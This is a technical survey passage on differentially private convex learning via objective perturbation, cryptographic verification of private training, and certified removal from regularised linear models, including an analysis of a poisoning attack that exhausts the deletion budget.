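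Redberg and colleagues also relax the assumption that each example's gradient has length at most L, by capping the length at a threshold C before summing the gradients. For convex losses that depend only on the score, the capped gradients are still the gradients of a convex function with the same bound on its curvature, so the proof holds with C in place of L. This allows the squared loss, whose gradient is unbounded. The cap also changes the function that training minimises, so a low C distorts the solution.

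In October 2026, Austin Watkins and Raman Arora showed in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* that the second noise is unnecessary for one solver. They draw the noise once, start from zero weights, take N ordinary gradient steps on the noisy objective and release the last point. They prove that if N is large enough and the noise vector is not unusually long, each output still corresponds to exactly one noise vector, as the 2011 argument requires, so they can compare probability densities as in the original proof. The chance of an unusually long vector is counted in δ, and the remaining corrections to ε shrink geometrically as N grows.

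The number of steps needed is about 2κ times a logarithm that depends weakly on n and d, where κ is the ratio of the objective's largest possible curvature to λ. For logistic regression with λ = 0.0028, κ is about 90, so a logarithm of 25 would mean roughly 4,500 passes over the data. Halving λ nearly doubles the number of passes, so a stronger penalty also makes training faster.

The expected drop in accuracy is the usual one for objective perturbation, dσ²/(2n²λ), plus a term that goes to zero as N grows. However, the developer can no longer use any solver, and the second derivative of the loss must change smoothly. The logistic loss meets this condition, but the Huber loss that Chaudhuri and colleagues used for support vector machines does not, because its second derivative jumps.

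### A tighter count of the privacy loss

Redberg and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier analyses with Gaussian noise. As in the 2011 proof, the privacy loss at an output w (the logarithm of the ratio between its two probability densities) has one part from curvature and one from the noise. For two datasets that differ by an example x, whose loss has gradient g at w, the noise part is at most

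|b·g|/σ² + ||g||²/(2σ²)

Earlier proofs treated b·g as a Gaussian random number, as if g were fixed in advance. But g depends on w, and w depends on b. If g could line up with b, their product would grow with the length of b, and the guarantee would weaken as the number of features rises. Redberg and colleagues repair the proof by requiring the loss to depend on the weights only through w·x. The gradient then always points along x, whatever the noise is, and |b·g| is at most L times the size of a single Gaussian number. The total privacy loss is at most

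−ln(1 − c/(nλ)) + L²/(2σ²) + |X|

where X is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation L/σ. The repair narrows the assumptions on paper, but logistic regression and the other linear models in this literature already satisfy it.

The formula also allows less noise. For all but very small ε, its δ is twice that of plain Gaussian noise at a reduced ε, which is ε minus the curvature term −ln(1 − c/(nλ)). The 2012 theorem uses the same formula for σ however strong the penalty is. The table compares the two formulas for logistic regression (L = 1, c = 1/4) at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001.

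| nλ | λ on Adult | σ, 2012 theorem | σ, 2023 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.00011 | 99 | 63 |
| 12.5 | 0.00028 | 99 | 40 |
| 125 | 0.0028 | 99 | 33 |

The λ in the last row is close to the value at which objective perturbation did best on the Adult dataset in 2011. In that row, the new analysis cuts the noise to a third of its earlier level without changing the algorithm, so the model loses less accuracy.

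Little further improvement is possible at this penalty. Redberg and colleagues consider the linear loss w·x, for which the noisy solution is −(x + b)/(nλ) with the example and −b/(nλ) without it. Objective perturbation is then the same as adding Gaussian noise to a vector that can shift by L/(nλ). Any general analysis must cover this case, so it cannot give a stronger guarantee than the exact one here, which needs σ of about 31.

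### Objective perturbation against private gradient descent

The main competitor to objective perturbation is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step it draws a random batch of examples, caps the length of each example's gradient, adds the gradients up, adds Gaussian noise and moves the weights. Privacy loss accumulates over the steps. DP-SGD does not need a convex loss or an exact solution, so it became the standard method for neural networks. On linear models, some comparisons favoured DP-SGD, but Iyengar and colleagues reported the opposite.

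Redberg and colleagues argue that such comparisons usually leave out the privacy loss from tuning, which grows with each learning rate a DP-SGD developer tries. With objective perturbation, the guarantee depends on the noise and the final gradient, so the developer can try any number of learning rates on the same noisy objective without further privacy loss.

The noise σ and the penalty λ do affect the guarantee. Redberg and colleagues set them without using the data, choosing the smallest λ for which σ is at most 1.3 times the value plain Gaussian noise would need. With features of length at most 1, this gives roughly the middle row of the table above.

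They compared three methods at δ = 0.00001, averaging over ten trials. The first is DP-SGD with the best of ten learning rates, without counting the privacy loss from the search. The second is DP-SGD with the search's privacy loss counted, using a selection method that tries a random number of learning rates, 15 on average. The third is their own version of approximate minima perturbation. Synthetic-L is an artificial low-dimensional dataset.

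| Data | ε | DP-SGD, free tuning | DP-SGD, tuning paid for | Objective perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.61% | 78.32% | 81.37% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.54% | 82.40% | 83.18% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.19% | 83.66% | 83.99% |
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 93.85% | 77.34% | 90.05% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 95.25% | 93.15% | 94.50% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.43% | 95.17% | 95.30% |

DP-SGD with free tuning has the highest accuracy in every row, so objective perturbation is not the better optimiser. Its advantage is that it avoids using privacy budget on the tuning search, which matters most when ε is small. At ε = 8 the last two columns differ by at most a third of a percentage point.

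The experiment may overstate the privacy loss from tuning DP-SGD. The learning rates ranged from 10^−8 to 10^−1, and a developer with some experience would search a much narrower range or use a default. Redberg and colleagues also point out that their accounting for DP-SGD is not the tightest available, because the best results on private tuning use a different measure of privacy. However, they tuned only the learning rate. A developer who also had to choose the batch size and the number of passes over the data would incur a larger privacy loss.

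The Adult result also shows how much the method has improved. At ε = 0.1, Chaudhuri and colleagues reached 78.4% accuracy with the best λ, without counting the choice of λ toward the privacy budget. Redberg and colleagues reached 81.4% with a λ chosen in advance, compared with about 84.7% without privacy. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, since the later one allows δ > 0, prepares the data differently and protects against the removal of a training point instead of its replacement.

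In theory, objective perturbation also needs less computation than DP-SGD. To reach the best possible accuracy guarantee, DP-SGD needs a number of gradient evaluations proportional to n². Redberg and colleagues' version of objective perturbation needs about n log n, because it can use any fast solver for convex problems.

### Noise that supplies the curvature

Cortild and Cartis change the penalty, which stays fixed in all these methods. Their quadratic objective perturbation adds to n times the objective

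a·(w − w_c) + (s²/2)(w − w_c)ᵀW(w − w_c)

where a is a Gaussian vector, s sets the strength of the second term, and w_c is a point that the developer fixes without looking at the data, such as zero. W is a random matrix GGᵀ, where G has d rows, more than d + 1 columns and independent standard Gaussian entries. With these dimensions W curves the objective upward in every direction, so the random term also does the job of the L2 penalty.

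In the privacy argument, the vector a hides the sum of the gradients at w_c, so the method needs a limit on gradients only at that point. With that sum hidden, Cortild and Cartis can tilt every example's loss so that its minimum lies at w_c. Exchanging one example for another then changes only the curvature of the objective, and the randomness of W hides that change. If the solver stops early, a small amount of noise added to the final weights hides the resulting error, as in approximate minima perturbation.

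This helps with the squared loss, for example. Its gradient (w·x − y)x grows without limit as w grows, but at w = 0 it is −yx, which is bounded if the data are bounded. Cortild and Cartis tested linear and quadratic noise on L1-penalised linear regression with the weights confined to a region. As they widened the region, the error with linear noise rose, because that noise must be scaled to the largest gradient anywhere in the region, while the error with quadratic noise stayed level.

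The relaxed assumption requires stronger regularisation. For a loss with curvature at most c in a single direction, the theorem requires the random term to add curvature of at least 16c/ε₁ in every direction, where ε₁ is the part of ε reserved for this step. The fixed penalty of Kifer and colleagues needs to add only 2c/ε, so quadratic noise pulls the weights towards w_c at least eight times as hard as that minimum penalty. Linear noise is probably more accurate for logistic regression, whose gradients are bounded anyway.

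### Noise scaled to the features

Linear noise also works poorly when features have very different scales. The noise reaches the weights through the inverse of the curvature, so a feature with small values gets a very noisy weight. Developers would normally rescale the features first, but computing the scales from private data uses up privacy budget.

In *Stabilizing Private LASSO under Heterogeneous Covariates via Anisotropic Objective Perturbation*, Tanzawa and Sakata (2026) propose adding noise to the objective in proportion to v_i, the square of feature i's scale, while keeping the average noise power the same. The inverse curvature then makes the noise on the weights roughly equal. A weak feature's weight is also more likely to fall below the threshold at which the L1 penalty sets it to zero, which hides whatever the weight might reveal.

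They tested the idea on simulated data with 1,000 features, 500 examples, and 10% of the true weights nonzero. With equal noise, their iterative solver failed to converge above a certain noise level. Scaled noise kept the solver stable and gave lower prediction error at the same level of privacy.

Tanzawa and Sakata measure privacy only on average, without an (ε, δ) guarantee, and too much noise made both privacy and accuracy worse, as in their earlier study with equal noise. The developer must also get the scales v_i from a public source or estimate them at some loss of privacy. Within those limits, scaling the noise improves accuracy for a penalty that the 2011 theory excluded.

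### Can a different noise distribution beat the Gaussian?

The largest reported gain comes from Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*. When d is large, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is almost always close to σ√d. Their "product noise" instead multiplies a uniformly random direction by the absolute value of a single Gaussian number, so most draws are short and a few are long. According to their theorem, at δ = 0.00001 and in high dimensions, the average squared length of product noise is 127 times smaller than that of classic Gaussian noise with the same (ε, δ) guarantee.

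They applied product noise to DP-SGD and to two convex methods, output perturbation and approximate minima perturbation, and report higher accuracy at equal ε for the convex methods. On RCV1, a collection of news articles, logistic regression with product noise added to the trained weights reached 95.64% accuracy at ε = 0.1, compared with 93.79% for their non-private model. At ε = 0.003, product noise gave 74.46%, while the two Gaussian versions gave 65.43% and 70.80% at ten times that ε.

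The privacy claim behind these numbers conflicts with a theorem in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*. Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026) prove that, as the dimension grows, no additive noise with the same average squared length can achieve a smaller δ than Gaussian noise. The theorem holds for δ below a threshold of at least 0.64 at ε = 1, which covers every setting used in practice.

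The proof by Wei and colleagues also gives a lower bound on δ for product noise in high dimensions. The bound is the average, over the random length of the noise, of the δ that Gaussian noise of that length would have. For product noise of the size that Liu and colleagues prescribe at ε = 0.1, δ is therefore at least about 0.2 instead of 0.00001.

The error seems to lie in how Liu and colleagues compute the privacy loss. They compare only the densities of the noise's length, reasoning that its direction is uniform and cancels out. But the vector's density also contains the factor ||x||^(1−d), because noise of a given length is spread over a sphere whose area grows with that length. This factor differs between neighbouring datasets, and in high dimensions its contribution to the privacy loss is typically larger than the whole ε of 0.1. Wei and colleagues found an error in the proof for a closely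 related noise, R1SMG, and calculated that R1SMG gives much weaker privacy than Gaussian noise.

The problem also affects noise in the objective, because objective perturbation with the linear loss is the same as adding noise to a vector. The accuracy gains from product noise therefore come from weaker privacy and should not count as an advance at equal ε.

Wei and colleagues searched a family of noise distributions that includes the Gaussian and found some that, in low dimensions, have a mean squared error up to 15% lower than the Gaussian's at ε = 0.1. The gain shrinks quickly as the dimension grows, and they do not recommend replacing the Gaussian in general.

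### Checking a privacy claim from outside

People whose data went into a model usually have to trust the developer's word that noise was added, and testing the finished product does not settle the question. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training service with a hidden rule that makes it ignore privacy and release the dataset if the submitted data contain a valid digital signature. Testers without the signing key can neither trigger the rule nor detect it.

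The alternative is for the developer to prove that each training step was correct, using cryptography that keeps the data and the model secret. For DP-SGD this means checking nearly every gradient. An earlier team needed about 100 hours to verify a logistic regression on the MNIST digits, with about 225,000 gradients.

A regularised objective makes the check much shorter. If the objective is strongly convex, a small gradient proves that the weights are close to the minimum, regardless of how the developer found them. The verifier therefore needs to check only that the final gradient is small and that the developer drew the noise correctly. Approximate minima perturbation relies on the same two facts, so the same check should work for it.

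Bell and colleagues apply the idea to a method that adds noise to finished solutions. The method splits the data into about log₂ n parts, each half the size of the one before, and solves one regularised problem on each part. Each penalty is centred on the previous result and is eight times as strong as the previous penalty. The noise added to each solution is a quarter of the noise added to the one before.

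The verifier needs one gradient per training example, or 60,000 for MNIST, and the check took about 3 hours on a laptop. Training took less than 20 seconds because it needs no cryptography. Verification adds only computation, and the accuracy guarantee is still within a very slowly growing factor of the best possible. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and Bell and colleagues expect verification to be impractical for very large datasets.

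The same check works for deletion. After a request, the developer trains further on the retain set until the average gradient is no longer than a limit Δ, and then adds Gaussian noise to each weight with standard deviation

2Δ√ln(1/δ) / (λε)

A verifier who confirms the gradient and the noise knows, without seeing the retained data, that the result is statistically close to retraining. With λ = 0.01, Δ = 0.0001, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise's standard deviation is 0.07. Doubling λ or training until the gradient is half as long would halve that standard deviation.

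## Certified removal from regularised linear models

In 2020, Guo and colleagues combined the L2 penalty and the noise term b·w in a method for deleting single examples. They add b·w during initial training. For each deletion request, they correct the weights with one Newton update, bound the remaining error, and add that bound to a running total. They retrain once the total exceeds the amount b can mask. The method covers linear models with an L2 penalty and a smooth convex loss, such as logistic regression.

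### Deleting an example with one Newton update

The algebra is simplest with n times the training objective,

Σ ℓ(w·x_i, y_i) + (nλ/2)||w||² + b·w

because deleting an example then removes one loss and one share of the penalty, (λ/2)||w||², and leaves the noise term alone. Let w* be the trained weights. The gradient of the full objective is zero at w*, so the gradient of the retain set's objective there is −Δ, where

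Δ = ∇ℓ(w*·x_n, y_n) + λw*

is what the deleted example contributed. A Newton update treats the objective as a quadratic bowl with the curvature it has at w*, and moves to the bottom of that bowl:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain set's objective at w*. The formula does not contain b, because the linear term adds nothing to H and its gradient is the same before and after the deletion. The developer can therefore discard b after training, and should do so because anyone with both b and the retain set could compute the remaining error.

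With the squared loss, the objective is quadratic, so the update is exact. In the one-weight regression from the first section, with λ = 0.1, the outlier pulls the weight down to 0.06. Its Δ is 2.06, and the curvature without it is 3.15, with 2.25 from the nine ordinary examples and 0.9 from the penalty. The step is 2.06/3.15 = 0.66, which raises the weight to 0.71, the same as retraining. Least-squares regression therefore needs no noise, and the developer can choose λ purely for accuracy.

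Rounding errors build up over a long series of mathematically exact updates. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, ran a stress test of least-squares deletion that stored the data's summary matrices in 32-bit arithmetic. Of 9,000 outputs, 1,703 differed from the retrained model by more than the 0.1% tolerance, yet passed a check against the stored matrices, which had also drifted. With 64-bit storage, all 9,000 outputs were within the tolerance.

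The logistic loss is not quadratic, so its curvature changes along the step and the update slightly misses the minimum. In a dataset of ten examples with one feature and λ = 0.1, nine examples have x = 0.5 and the label +1, and an outlier has x = 1 and the label −1. Training without noise gives a weight of 0.981. Retraining without the outlier gives 1.568, and the Newton update gives 1.559. The gradient of the retain set's objective has length 0.83 at the old weight and 0.012 after the update. The length after the update is the gradient residual, which is zero only at the retrained solution.

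### Why the noise has to hide only the residual

The updated weights w⁻, whose residual is u, exactly minimise the retain set's objective with noise b − u rather than b. An observer trying to tell updating from retraining therefore has to tell the noise vector b − u from b. The two objectives are otherwise identical, including their curvature, because both contain only the retain set.

Under differential privacy, the noise has to hide the example's whole gradient, whereas certified removal only has to hide the residual. In the small logistic example, the residual is nearly 70 times shorter than Δ, so the noise can be nearly 70 times smaller.

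Suppose the residual has length at most r. Guo and colleagues show that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives (ε, δ)-certified removal if

σ = cr/ε, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

This c is unrelated to the curvature limit c in the previous two sections. Noise of a given σ can therefore hide a residual of length up to σε/c, which is the removal budget. With the 2011 noise, whose density falls off as exp(−(ε/r)||b||), the same argument gives δ = 0.

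The proof has a gap. It averages over the possible residuals as if they were independent of b, but the residual depends on b because the update starts from weights that do. The problem resembles the one Redberg and colleagues found in earlier analyses of Gaussian objective perturbation. If the developer made no update, the residual would be −Δ, and the 2011 proof had to reserve part of ε to account for its dependence on b. A Newton residual is much smaller and changes much less with b, so the missing correction is probably minor.

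### Two bounds on the residual

The developer could measure the residual directly with a pass over the retain set, but this would require keeping b. Guo and colleagues bound its length instead. Write s for the step H⁻¹Δ. The residual equals the change in curvature along the step, multiplied by the step itself. Their worst-case bound follows in three stages:

1. The second derivative of the loss changes at a rate of at most γ, and they use γ = 1/4 for the logistic loss. With features of length at most 1, the curvature of each example changes by at most γ||s|| along the step.
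2. The retain set has n − 1 examples, so the residual has length at most γ(n − 1)||s||².
3. If no example's gradient is longer than C, then Δ has length at most 2C. The penalty alone gives the retain set's objective a curvature of at least λ(n − 1), so the step has length at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)).

Combining these gives

||u|| ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

Doubling λ cuts this bound to a quarter, while doubling the dataset only halves it. The sensitivity bound 2/(nλ) treats the two equally. The difference arises because the residual depends on the square of the step, and λ shortens the step in both factors, whereas a larger n also adds examples whose curvature can change. (The third stage ignores b, which can lengthen Δ by about 0.02 in the example below.)

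For the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST, n is 11,982, and C is 1 for the logistic loss. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is 4.39, so noise with σ = 10 gives a budget of 2.28. The images have 784 pixels, so a typical b has length 280 and can shift the weights by at most 280/(nλ).

| λ | Worst-case residual per deletion | Deletions within the budget | Largest shift in the weights from a typical b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
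| 0.001 | 83 | 0 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 270 | 0.23 |

The bound of 83 in the first row is far too pessimistic. If the developer left the weights unchanged, the residual would be −Δ, whose length is at most about 2. The worst-case bound for the Newton update drops below 2 only when λ exceeds about 0.0065.

The second bound uses the step that the developer has actually computed. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the retain set, and ||X|| its largest singular value, meaning the most by which it can stretch a vector. Then

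||u|| ≤ γ · ||X|| · ||s|| · ||Xs||

Here Xs lists the changes in the scores of the retained examples. The worst-case bound assumes that the deleted example has the longest possible gradient and that the data supply no curvature in its direction. The data-dependent bound uses the actual step instead. It still depends on λ through H⁻¹, but mainly in directions where the retained examples supply little curvature. In the small logistic example, the worst-case bound is 11, the data-dependent bound is 0.19 and the true residual is 0.012.

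Guo and colleagues found the same ordering on MNIST. The worst-case bounds were several orders of magnitude above the data-dependent ones, which were far above the true residual. They list a tighter analysis as an open problem.

Part of the gap comes from two constants that are larger than necessary. The second derivative of the logistic loss never changes faster than 1/(6√3), about 0.096, so γ = 1/4 is 2.6 times too large. The bounds also use the largest possible curvature change for the whole step, although the average change is at most half of that. Correcting both would divide either bound by 5.2, allowing about five times as many deletions with the same λ and σ, without reducing accuracy.

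Dividing the worst-case residual by the curvature λ(n − 1) gives a bound on the distance to the retrained weights that falls as 1/n². *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the true distance after deleting k random examples from a model with d parameters is on average at least of order kd/n², and very rarely much more. The remaining looseness in the bound is therefore in the factors other than n, especially the powers of 1/λ.

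### Spending the budget

The full procedure works as follows. The developer

1. draws b with standard deviation σ, minimises the noisy objective and sets a running total β to zero;
2. computes Δ, H and the step s when a request arrives;
3. adds the data-dependent bound for this step to β;
4. adds s to the weights and releases them if β is at most σε/c;
5. otherwise draws a new b, retrains on the retain set and resets β to zero.

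The residual bounds add up over successive deletions because the weights after each update exactly minimise an objective with slightly different noise. The next deletion starts from that objective and adds its own residual, so the length of the total residual is at most the sum of the individual lengths. Each update corrects only for the newly deleted example and leaves earlier residuals in place. A Newton step on the full gradient would also remove most of the earlier error, but it needs the noise vector b and a pass over the data.

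The developer can do most of the computation before a request arrives by forming H, which takes time proportional to nd² for n training examples and d features. Inverting H takes time proportional to d³, and the data-dependent bound uses only d × d matrices, so the time to answer a request does not depend on n.

The developer can also delete m examples in one step, which takes one matrix inversion instead of m. But the worst-case bound then grows with m², because the m gradients may all point the same way and the developer computes the curvature only once. At λ = 0.01, the combined worst-case residual is about 8.3 for ten separate deletions and 83 for one deletion of ten examples. The gradients of random examples usually partly cancel, so the error in the 2025 result above is proportional to k rather than k². On MNIST, Guo and colleagues found that the accumulated data-dependent bound grew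 roughly linearly for both single deletions and batches of ten.

A developer who implements the method should follow the equations in the text of the 2020 paper, because the pseudocode differs from them in two places:

- The pseudocode for training has the penalty λn||w||², without the factor 1/2. Weights trained this way have twice the intended penalty, while the deletion step subtracts only half of the deleted example's share. Each deletion then leaves an extra error of about λw*, which the running total does not count.
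- The pseudocode for deletion leaves the penalty's curvature out of H. In the one-weight regression above, this would make the step 0.92 instead of 0.66 and give a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.71.

Zhao and colleagues reran the official code for the MNIST task with three random seeds and had to retrain at requests 251, 232 and 277, when the budget ran out. The code's published example uses σ = 10 and λ = 0.001. If those settings applied here, with the ε and δ from the table above, the average deletion added about 0.009 to the total charged against the budget, roughly 9,000 times less than the worst-case bound. In that case, the data-dependent bound allows about as many deletions at λ = 0.001 as the worst-case bound does at λ = 0.1.

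They also recomputed the budget while strictly controlling rounding errors, and this moved the forced retraining forward by two, zero and four requests in the three runs. Rounding therefore hardly affects the retrain interval. The residual of the final weights, bounded directly, was less than 1% of the budget in every run. The developer retrained because the bound had reached the budget, although b could still have masked an error many times larger than the actual one.

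### The 2020 experiments

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. For all but MNIST, they trained the linear model on features from a neural network.

| Dataset | Task | Source of the features | Time to delete | Time to retrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Tell 3s from 8s | Raw pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN | Recognise ten kinds of scene | Network trained on public images | 0.48 s | 124 s |
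| SST | Tell positive from negative film reviews | Language model trained on public text | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN | Read house numbers | Network trained with differential privacy | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

If a network is trained only on public data, the developer never has to remove private examples from it, only from the linear model trained on its features. For LSUN, Guo and colleagues used a training set of a million images. They took the features from an image network trained on a billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then trained ten linear classifiers, each separating one kind of scene from a sample of the others.

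Without support for deletion, the LSUN model had an accuracy of 88.6%. With enough regularisation and noise for more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1, accuracy fell to 83.3%. The paper describes this as a small drop, but the error rate rose from 11.4% to 16.7%, an increase of almost half. On SST, the ordinary model reached 89.0%, and a small loss of accuracy again allowed a large number of deletions.

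The gain in speed depends on whether the developer can batch deletion requests. Handling 10,000 LSUN requests one at a time takes 80 minutes with Newton updates and about two weeks with retraining. But a developer who can collect requests for a month could delete all 10,000 examples in a single retraining run of about two minutes and keep the higher accuracy. For a linear model on fixed features, giving up 5.3 points of accuracy for fast deletion makes sense only if requests need an immediate response.

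Linear models are still used on fixed features from newer networks. Zhao and colleagues ran streams of 1,000 deletions on a classifier built on the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to separate safe from unsafe answers. They used the squared loss, so the updates were exact, apart from rounding error, and needed no noise.

Retraining takes far more computation when the network has also learned from private data, as in the SVHN test. There, Guo and colleagues trained a small network with differential privacy and put a linear model with Newton updates on top. They prove that if the network is (ε₁, δ₁)-private and the linear model allows (ε₂, δ₂)-certified removal, the combination allows (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-certified removal.

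They compared this combination with a network trained entirely with differential privacy, requiring both to support ten deletions. The fully private network needs no update after a deletion, but group privacy weakens its guarantee with each one, so they trained it at a tenth of the target ε. At a total ε of about 0.1, its accuracy was 22.7%, hardly better than always predicting the most common digit, while the private feature extractor with a removable linear layer reached 71.2%.

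The linear layer does better because its noise only has to hide the gradient residuals, so it can learn almost normally and partly correct for the noisy features it receives. The comparison slightly favoured the fully private network, since group privacy also multiplies δ by about ten and the baseline's δ was not reduced to compensate. The 0.27-second time covers only the linear layer. The extractor's guarantee covers ten deletions at this ε, so an eleventh requires either a weaker guarantee or another 1.5 hours of training.

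### Conditions on the guarantee

The Newton update assumes that the original weights are the exact minimum. If the solver stops early, the remaining gradient becomes part of the residual. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, measured this effect on a regression that predicts depth from 38,400 image patches. For this loss, the update is exact if it starts from the minimum. After 1,000 steps of gradient descent, however, the Newton method certified only ε ≈ 4,000, which is effectively no protection. It took about 5,000 steps to become competitive with their own method, which fine-tunes with noisy gradient steps.

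This objection applies mainly to plain gradient descent. Guo and colleagues used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature as it runs and converges much faster. They also note that a small extra error term accounts for stopping at an approximate minimum. A stronger penalty helps too, because it speeds up convergence and shrinks the residual.

The guarantee also covers only one released model at a time. The developer reuses the same b until the next retraining, so an observer can compare models released after successive deletions, all of which contain the same noise. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, distinguish a guarantee for each release from one for the whole sequence, and add fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at every release. For the same error in the weights, covering a sequence of T releases takes about √T times as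 much noise as covering one, so 100 releases need about ten times as much.

More computation can offset the extra noise. Shang and colleagues study models with about as many parameters as examples. Their Newton steps use the whole gradient, so each step also corrects errors left by earlier deletions. If the developer may keep an unpublished, noise-free copy of the weights, one step per deletion is enough to certify each release, and two are enough to certify the whole sequence. If the developer may keep only the published weights, the noise carries over into the next deletion, so two steps are enough for each release and three for the sequence.

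### Which examples are hard to delete

The data-dependent bound contains the step twice, in ||s|| and in ||Xs||. Removing an example that needs a step ten times as long as a typical one, in a similar direction, therefore uses about 100 times as much of the budget. The oddly shaped digits that needed the largest corrections in the ranking by Guo and colleagues thus use up the budget fastest.

The step H⁻¹Δ is long when Δ is large, which mostly means that the model predicts the example badly, or when curvature is low in the direction of Δ, which happens when few retained examples have similar features. Outliers often meet both conditions. A model can also fit an unusual example well because nothing else in the data constrains the weights in that direction, and then the step can be long even though the error is small.

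Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, turn the link with prediction error into a theorem. For any weights w, they define the prediction error π(w) on the deleted data as the length of the deleted examples' average loss gradient plus λw. If the deleted examples make up a share q of the dataset, then, with an L2 penalty,

distance between the original and the retrained weights ≤ (q/λ) · π(retrained weights)

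The one-weight regression at λ = 1 illustrates this. Its ten examples give q = 0.1.

| Deleted example | Prediction error after retraining | Bound on the shift | Actual shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The outlier | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| An ordinary example | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

If the retrained model predicts the deleted data well, the original model was already close to the retrained one. The bound is much looser when λ is small because it uses only the penalty's curvature. At λ = 0.1, the bound on the weight shift from removing the outlier is 2.8, while the actual shift is 0.66.

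Doikov and Koloskova also bound the number of Newton steps needed to get within a chosen distance of the retrained weights. They add extra curvature to each step, in proportion to the current gradient, so that the method converges even from far away. The number of steps grows with q·π/λ, but only logarithmically with the required precision. Here π is now the prediction error of the original model, which for a single deleted example is the length of Δ. A developer can therefore estimate from the original model how many steps a deletion will need, and a larger λ reduces that number for every deletion.

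In their method, the developer adds noise after the last step, with less in directions where the retained data are plentiful. The noise is proportional to the remaining distance, so a few more Newton steps can greatly reduce the amount needed. Guo and colleagues take one step per deletion and must set the noise level before any request arrives. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and assumes that the original weights are an exact minimum.

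In a depth regression experiment, Benarroch and colleagues calibrate the noise to each deleted example instead of the worst one, which gives an idea of how much examples differ in practice. Across all 38,400 training examples, the median noise level was 11 times lower than the level that would cover every example, and for 98.9% of the examples it was at most half that level.

The removal budget benefits from the same variation, since each deletion uses only what its own step requires. But how soon the model must be retrained then depends on which records are deleted. The example run published with the MNIST code deletes randomly chosen digits, most of which are easy to remove. If people with unusual records ask for deletion more often than others, the budget will run out sooner, and an attacker can deliberately cause this by submitting examples designed to require long steps.

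## A poisoning attack that forces retraining, and what regularisation and noise do against it

Under certified removal, every deletion adds to a running total, and the developer has to retrain when the total passes the removal budget σε/c. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) showed that someone who contributes training data can exploit this with what they call a slow-down attack. The attacker alters a few of their own examples before training, so that deleting each one uses up far more of the budget than an ordinary deletion, then asks the developer to delete them. The model stays about as accurate and the certificate stays valid, but the developer retrains more often and loses much of the time that fast deletion was meant to save.

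### What the attacker controls

The attacker runs one or more user accounts, some of which may be fake. Through them, the attacker can change the features of contributed examples within limits, leaving the labels unchanged, and can later submit deletion requests. Marchant and colleagues impose the limits because they assume the developer checks for invalid values, such as impossible pixel brightness, and sometimes inspects examples by hand. They also assume the developer has no defence specific to this attack.

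The attacker has one of two levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the other users' training data and the state of the model, except for the noise vector b. A grey-box attacker knows only what kind of model the developer trains, and has to use similar data from another source.

The amount each deletion adds to the running total grows roughly with the square of the Newton step, so the attacker designs examples that need an unusually long step to delete.

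The amount is a loose upper bound on the gradient residual. Marchant and colleagues do not report the true residual for altered examples, so it is unclear how many of the retrainings in their experiments were necessary.

### How λ and σ change the effect

The main experiment uses logistic regression on the 3s and 8s from MNIST (11,982 training digits), with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. These values give a removal budget of 0.228 at σ = 1 and 2.28 at σ = 10. A white-box attacker replaces randomly chosen training digits with altered versions. The changes to an image's 784 pixels total at most 39, where 1 is the difference between black and white. After training, the attacker requests the deletion of the altered digits one at a time. The retrain interval is the number of requests the developer handles with fast updates before the first full retraining. All results are means over 100 runs.

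| σ | λ | Accuracy without attack | Retrain interval without attack | Retrain interval under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10^−5 | 0.962 | 3.58 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 10^−4 | **0.968** | 5.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 10^−3 | 0.958 | 16.4 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 10^−2 | 0.926 | 188 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 10^−5 | 0.919 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10^−4 | 0.932 | 9.32 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 10^−3 | 0.954 | 132 | 8.15 |
| 10 | 10^−2 | 0.926 | **1,640** | **512** |

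The accuracy is for the initial model, before any deletion. The altered digits changed it by at most 0.001, except in the last row, where it fell to 0.920.

Marchant and colleagues use σ = 10 and λ = 10^−3 by default because these settings balance accuracy and fast deletion when there is no attack. With these settings, deleting an ordinary digit uses about 0.017 of the budget of 2.28, and deleting an altered digit uses about 0.27. The altered digit uses about 16 times as much because its deletion takes a step about four times as long.

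A developer choosing settings for accuracy alone would pick σ = 1 and λ = 10^−4. Without an attack, that model handles only about six deletions before retraining. Under attack, the first deletion request triggered retraining in every run.

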